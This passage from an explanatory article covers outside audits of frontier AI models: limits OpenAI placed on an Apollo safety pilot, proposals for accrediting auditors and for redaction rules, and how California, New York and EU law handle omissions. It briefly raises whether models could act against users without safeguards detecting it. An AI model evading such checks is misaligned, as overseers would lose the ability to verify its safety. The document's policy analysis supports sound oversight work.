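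Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack, and was later one of three safety employees it fired. After the November announcement, he called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. As a result, Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect this. Because Apollo has the right to discuss these limits, readers will know why if its report reaches no firm conclusion, but they still won't know whether the models are safe.

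### An auditor for the auditors

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues had proposed ways to reduce this dependence. They observed that developers usually give evaluators access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. The autumn agreements improved on these arrangements mainly by making more of the terms public.

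Brundage and colleagues would standardise the terms so that a company couldn't shop around for a lenient auditor. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry, in either direction. Brundage and colleagues also call for exploring ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. One option is to refuse payment, as Transluce does, but then donors must cover the cost.

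Companies would get a structured chance to correct factual errors, but not to unduly influence the conclusions. The public could receive a summary or redacted report, while the full version went to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, regulators. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce already includes the board, but neither company's published terms include a regulator.

The most ambitious proposal is an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit companies listed on US stock markets. It would be a nonprofit whose standards needed government approval. It could hold auditors to account, for example by withdrawing their accreditation, so they would have to worry about losing the right to work as well as losing a client. It could also check redactions by reading the full text of some reports and publishing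 how often it thought a removal was unjustified.

Brundage and colleagues also define four "AI Assurance Levels" that describe how much an audit can establish. Current best practice is at the first level. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth, and Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible. So even evaluators who see the full text of every report have to assume that the company isn't withholding other documents from them.

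Audit findings would also come with an expiry condition, because a conclusion can become outdated within days or weeks when a model or its safeguards change. Redactions would benefit from an expiry condition too. For example, the hypothetical company's reason for hiding its filter's threshold no longer applies once it replaces the filter.

Contributors to the proposal include staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know from experience where current agreements fail, and their organisations would probably get more work if governments adopted the plan.

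### What the law lets developers leave out

A law can require what would otherwise depend on a company's goodwill, but the main laws and codes on frontier AI assign this duty differently. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, and to publish a report with each new frontier model. Developers may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws.

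A developer that redacts information must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The hypothetical company could redact its filter's threshold, but it would have to tell readers something like "we have removed a filter setting to protect public safety". Redactions for commercial reasons are also legal if the company identifies them as commercial.

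The law is weak here because nobody outside the company automatically receives the full text. California's Office of Emergency Services gets reports of serious incidents and summaries of how developers assess the risks of using their own models internally. It doesn't get the unredacted version of each published document, so it can't routinely compare the stated reason for an omission with the omitted text. An employee could notice a false reason, and the law protects some employees who report serious dangers or violations.

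Anthropic's footnotes to its Opus 4.6 report, from the first months after the law took effect, show how short such an explanation can be. The label "Intellectual property protection" gives a justification but barely describes the character of the missing text. METR could confirm that the labels were mostly accurate only because Anthropic chose to show it the original text.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI relies on a regulator instead. Companies sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories that make the most capable models give the European Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each of those models, with no redactions except those required by national security law.

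The public gets much less under the code. Signatories publish summaries only if and as far as they are needed to assess or reduce the most serious risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine their safeguards. The code doesn't require them to explain each removal to readers.

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version let developers redact their safety protocols to protect public safety, trade secrets and privacy, or to comply with other confidentiality laws. State officials could ask for the protocol with only the redactions federal law required. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

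| Rules | Grounds for leaving something out | Must readers get a reason? | Who receives the full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Yes, as far as secrecy allows | Nobody automatically, but the developer has to keep it for five years |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Public safety, trade secrets, privacy, other laws | No | State officials on request, apart from redactions that federal law requires |
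| EU code of practice | Effectiveness of safeguards, sensitive commercial information | No | The AI Office, apart from redactions that national security law requires |

California's rule is the most useful to readers, and the European one to officials checking an omission. The two would work well together, because a published reason is more credible when an official has the text needed to test it. All three rules accept commercial secrecy as a separate ground for omission, so a developer has less need to disguise a trade secret as a security risk, but none lists embarrassment as a ground.

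A regulator with the full text could check a random sample of redactions instead of reading them all. Suppose a company makes 40 redactions and 4 of them are unjustified. An official who reads 10 chosen at random has about a 70% chance of finding at least one of the 4. A company that expected such checks would have reason to label its redactions honestly. The official might be unable to tell the public what the text contained, since the AI Act also requires authorities to protect trade secrets. But the official could publish how many of the sampled redactions were unjustified.

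### A federal testing framework that the public can't read

Governments also withhold information about their own testing. On 4 August 2026, Axios reported that the White House wouldn't publish its updated framework for the voluntary testing of frontier models. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the public wouldn't learn which companies the framework covers, which ones the government has invited, what criteria the testers use, or which "trusted partners" get early access to models. The government also wouldn't publish the reasoning behind its results.

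Readers of a company's redacted report can at least see the rest of the document. Here the government withholds the whole framework, so nobody outside the process can judge whether a particular part needed to stay secret. Participating companies may know what the testers look for, but they have little reason to complain about a process that approves their products.

Cato mainly argues that testing exists to build trust and that secret testing can't do this. If the government approves a model, people may suspect that the company had political friends or that testers ignored a flaw. If the government acts against a model, as it did with the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, people may suspect the opposite. Cato also asks whether a company could still be liable for harm if the government had accepted its false safety claim.

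Cato concedes that the government shouldn't release anything that would help someone carry out a cyberattack with AI, but says targeted restrictions could protect those details. It sees no justification for hiding the definitions of "covered model" and "state of the art", or the evaluation criteria.

The concession fits the distinction between a test's design and its content. For example, the government could announce that a chatbot fails if it gives useful answers to more than 5 of 100 dangerous chemistry questions, but keep the questions secret. Knowing the threshold wouldn't help an attacker. Some criteria would be more sensitive, such as a list of the attack methods testers try, because attackers could look for methods that aren't on it.

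Cato goes too far in concluding that a framework which raises more questions than it answers is worse than none. Even if the public doesn't trust them, secret tests can warn officials about a dangerous model before its release and give the developer a chance to repair it. But these benefits depend on the testers being competent and fair, which outsiders couldn't check under the reported plan. Cato would prefer Congress to write rules that outlast a single administration.

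### How much companies leave out in practice

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scores developers out of 100 on what they publish. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. This wide spread suggests that most of the missing information isn't inherently too dangerous to publish, though IBM's models are less capable than the most advanced ones, so it may have less to withhold.

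Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI a zero for disclosing how it acquires training data. The company had stated that its o3 and o4-mini models learned from public information on the internet, information from partners, and information that users and human trainers provide. That statement names broad sources but gives almost no detail about how OpenAI obtained the data. Such details would be of little help to an attacker trying to get past a chemistry filter, so OpenAI more likely withheld them out of commercial or legal caution than to prevent misuse. The index can't confirm this, because it records whether information is public and not why a company withheld it.

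Companies rarely commit in advance to rules about what they will withhold. A December 2025 review of their safety frameworks found criteria for redaction lacking. Without such criteria, an evaluator who reads the full text can only give a personal opinion on whether a redaction was reasonable. If the hypothetical company had promised to redact only details that would help someone get past a safeguard still in use, the evaluator could hold it to that promise. The company could then remove the threshold, but not the account of the month without a filter.
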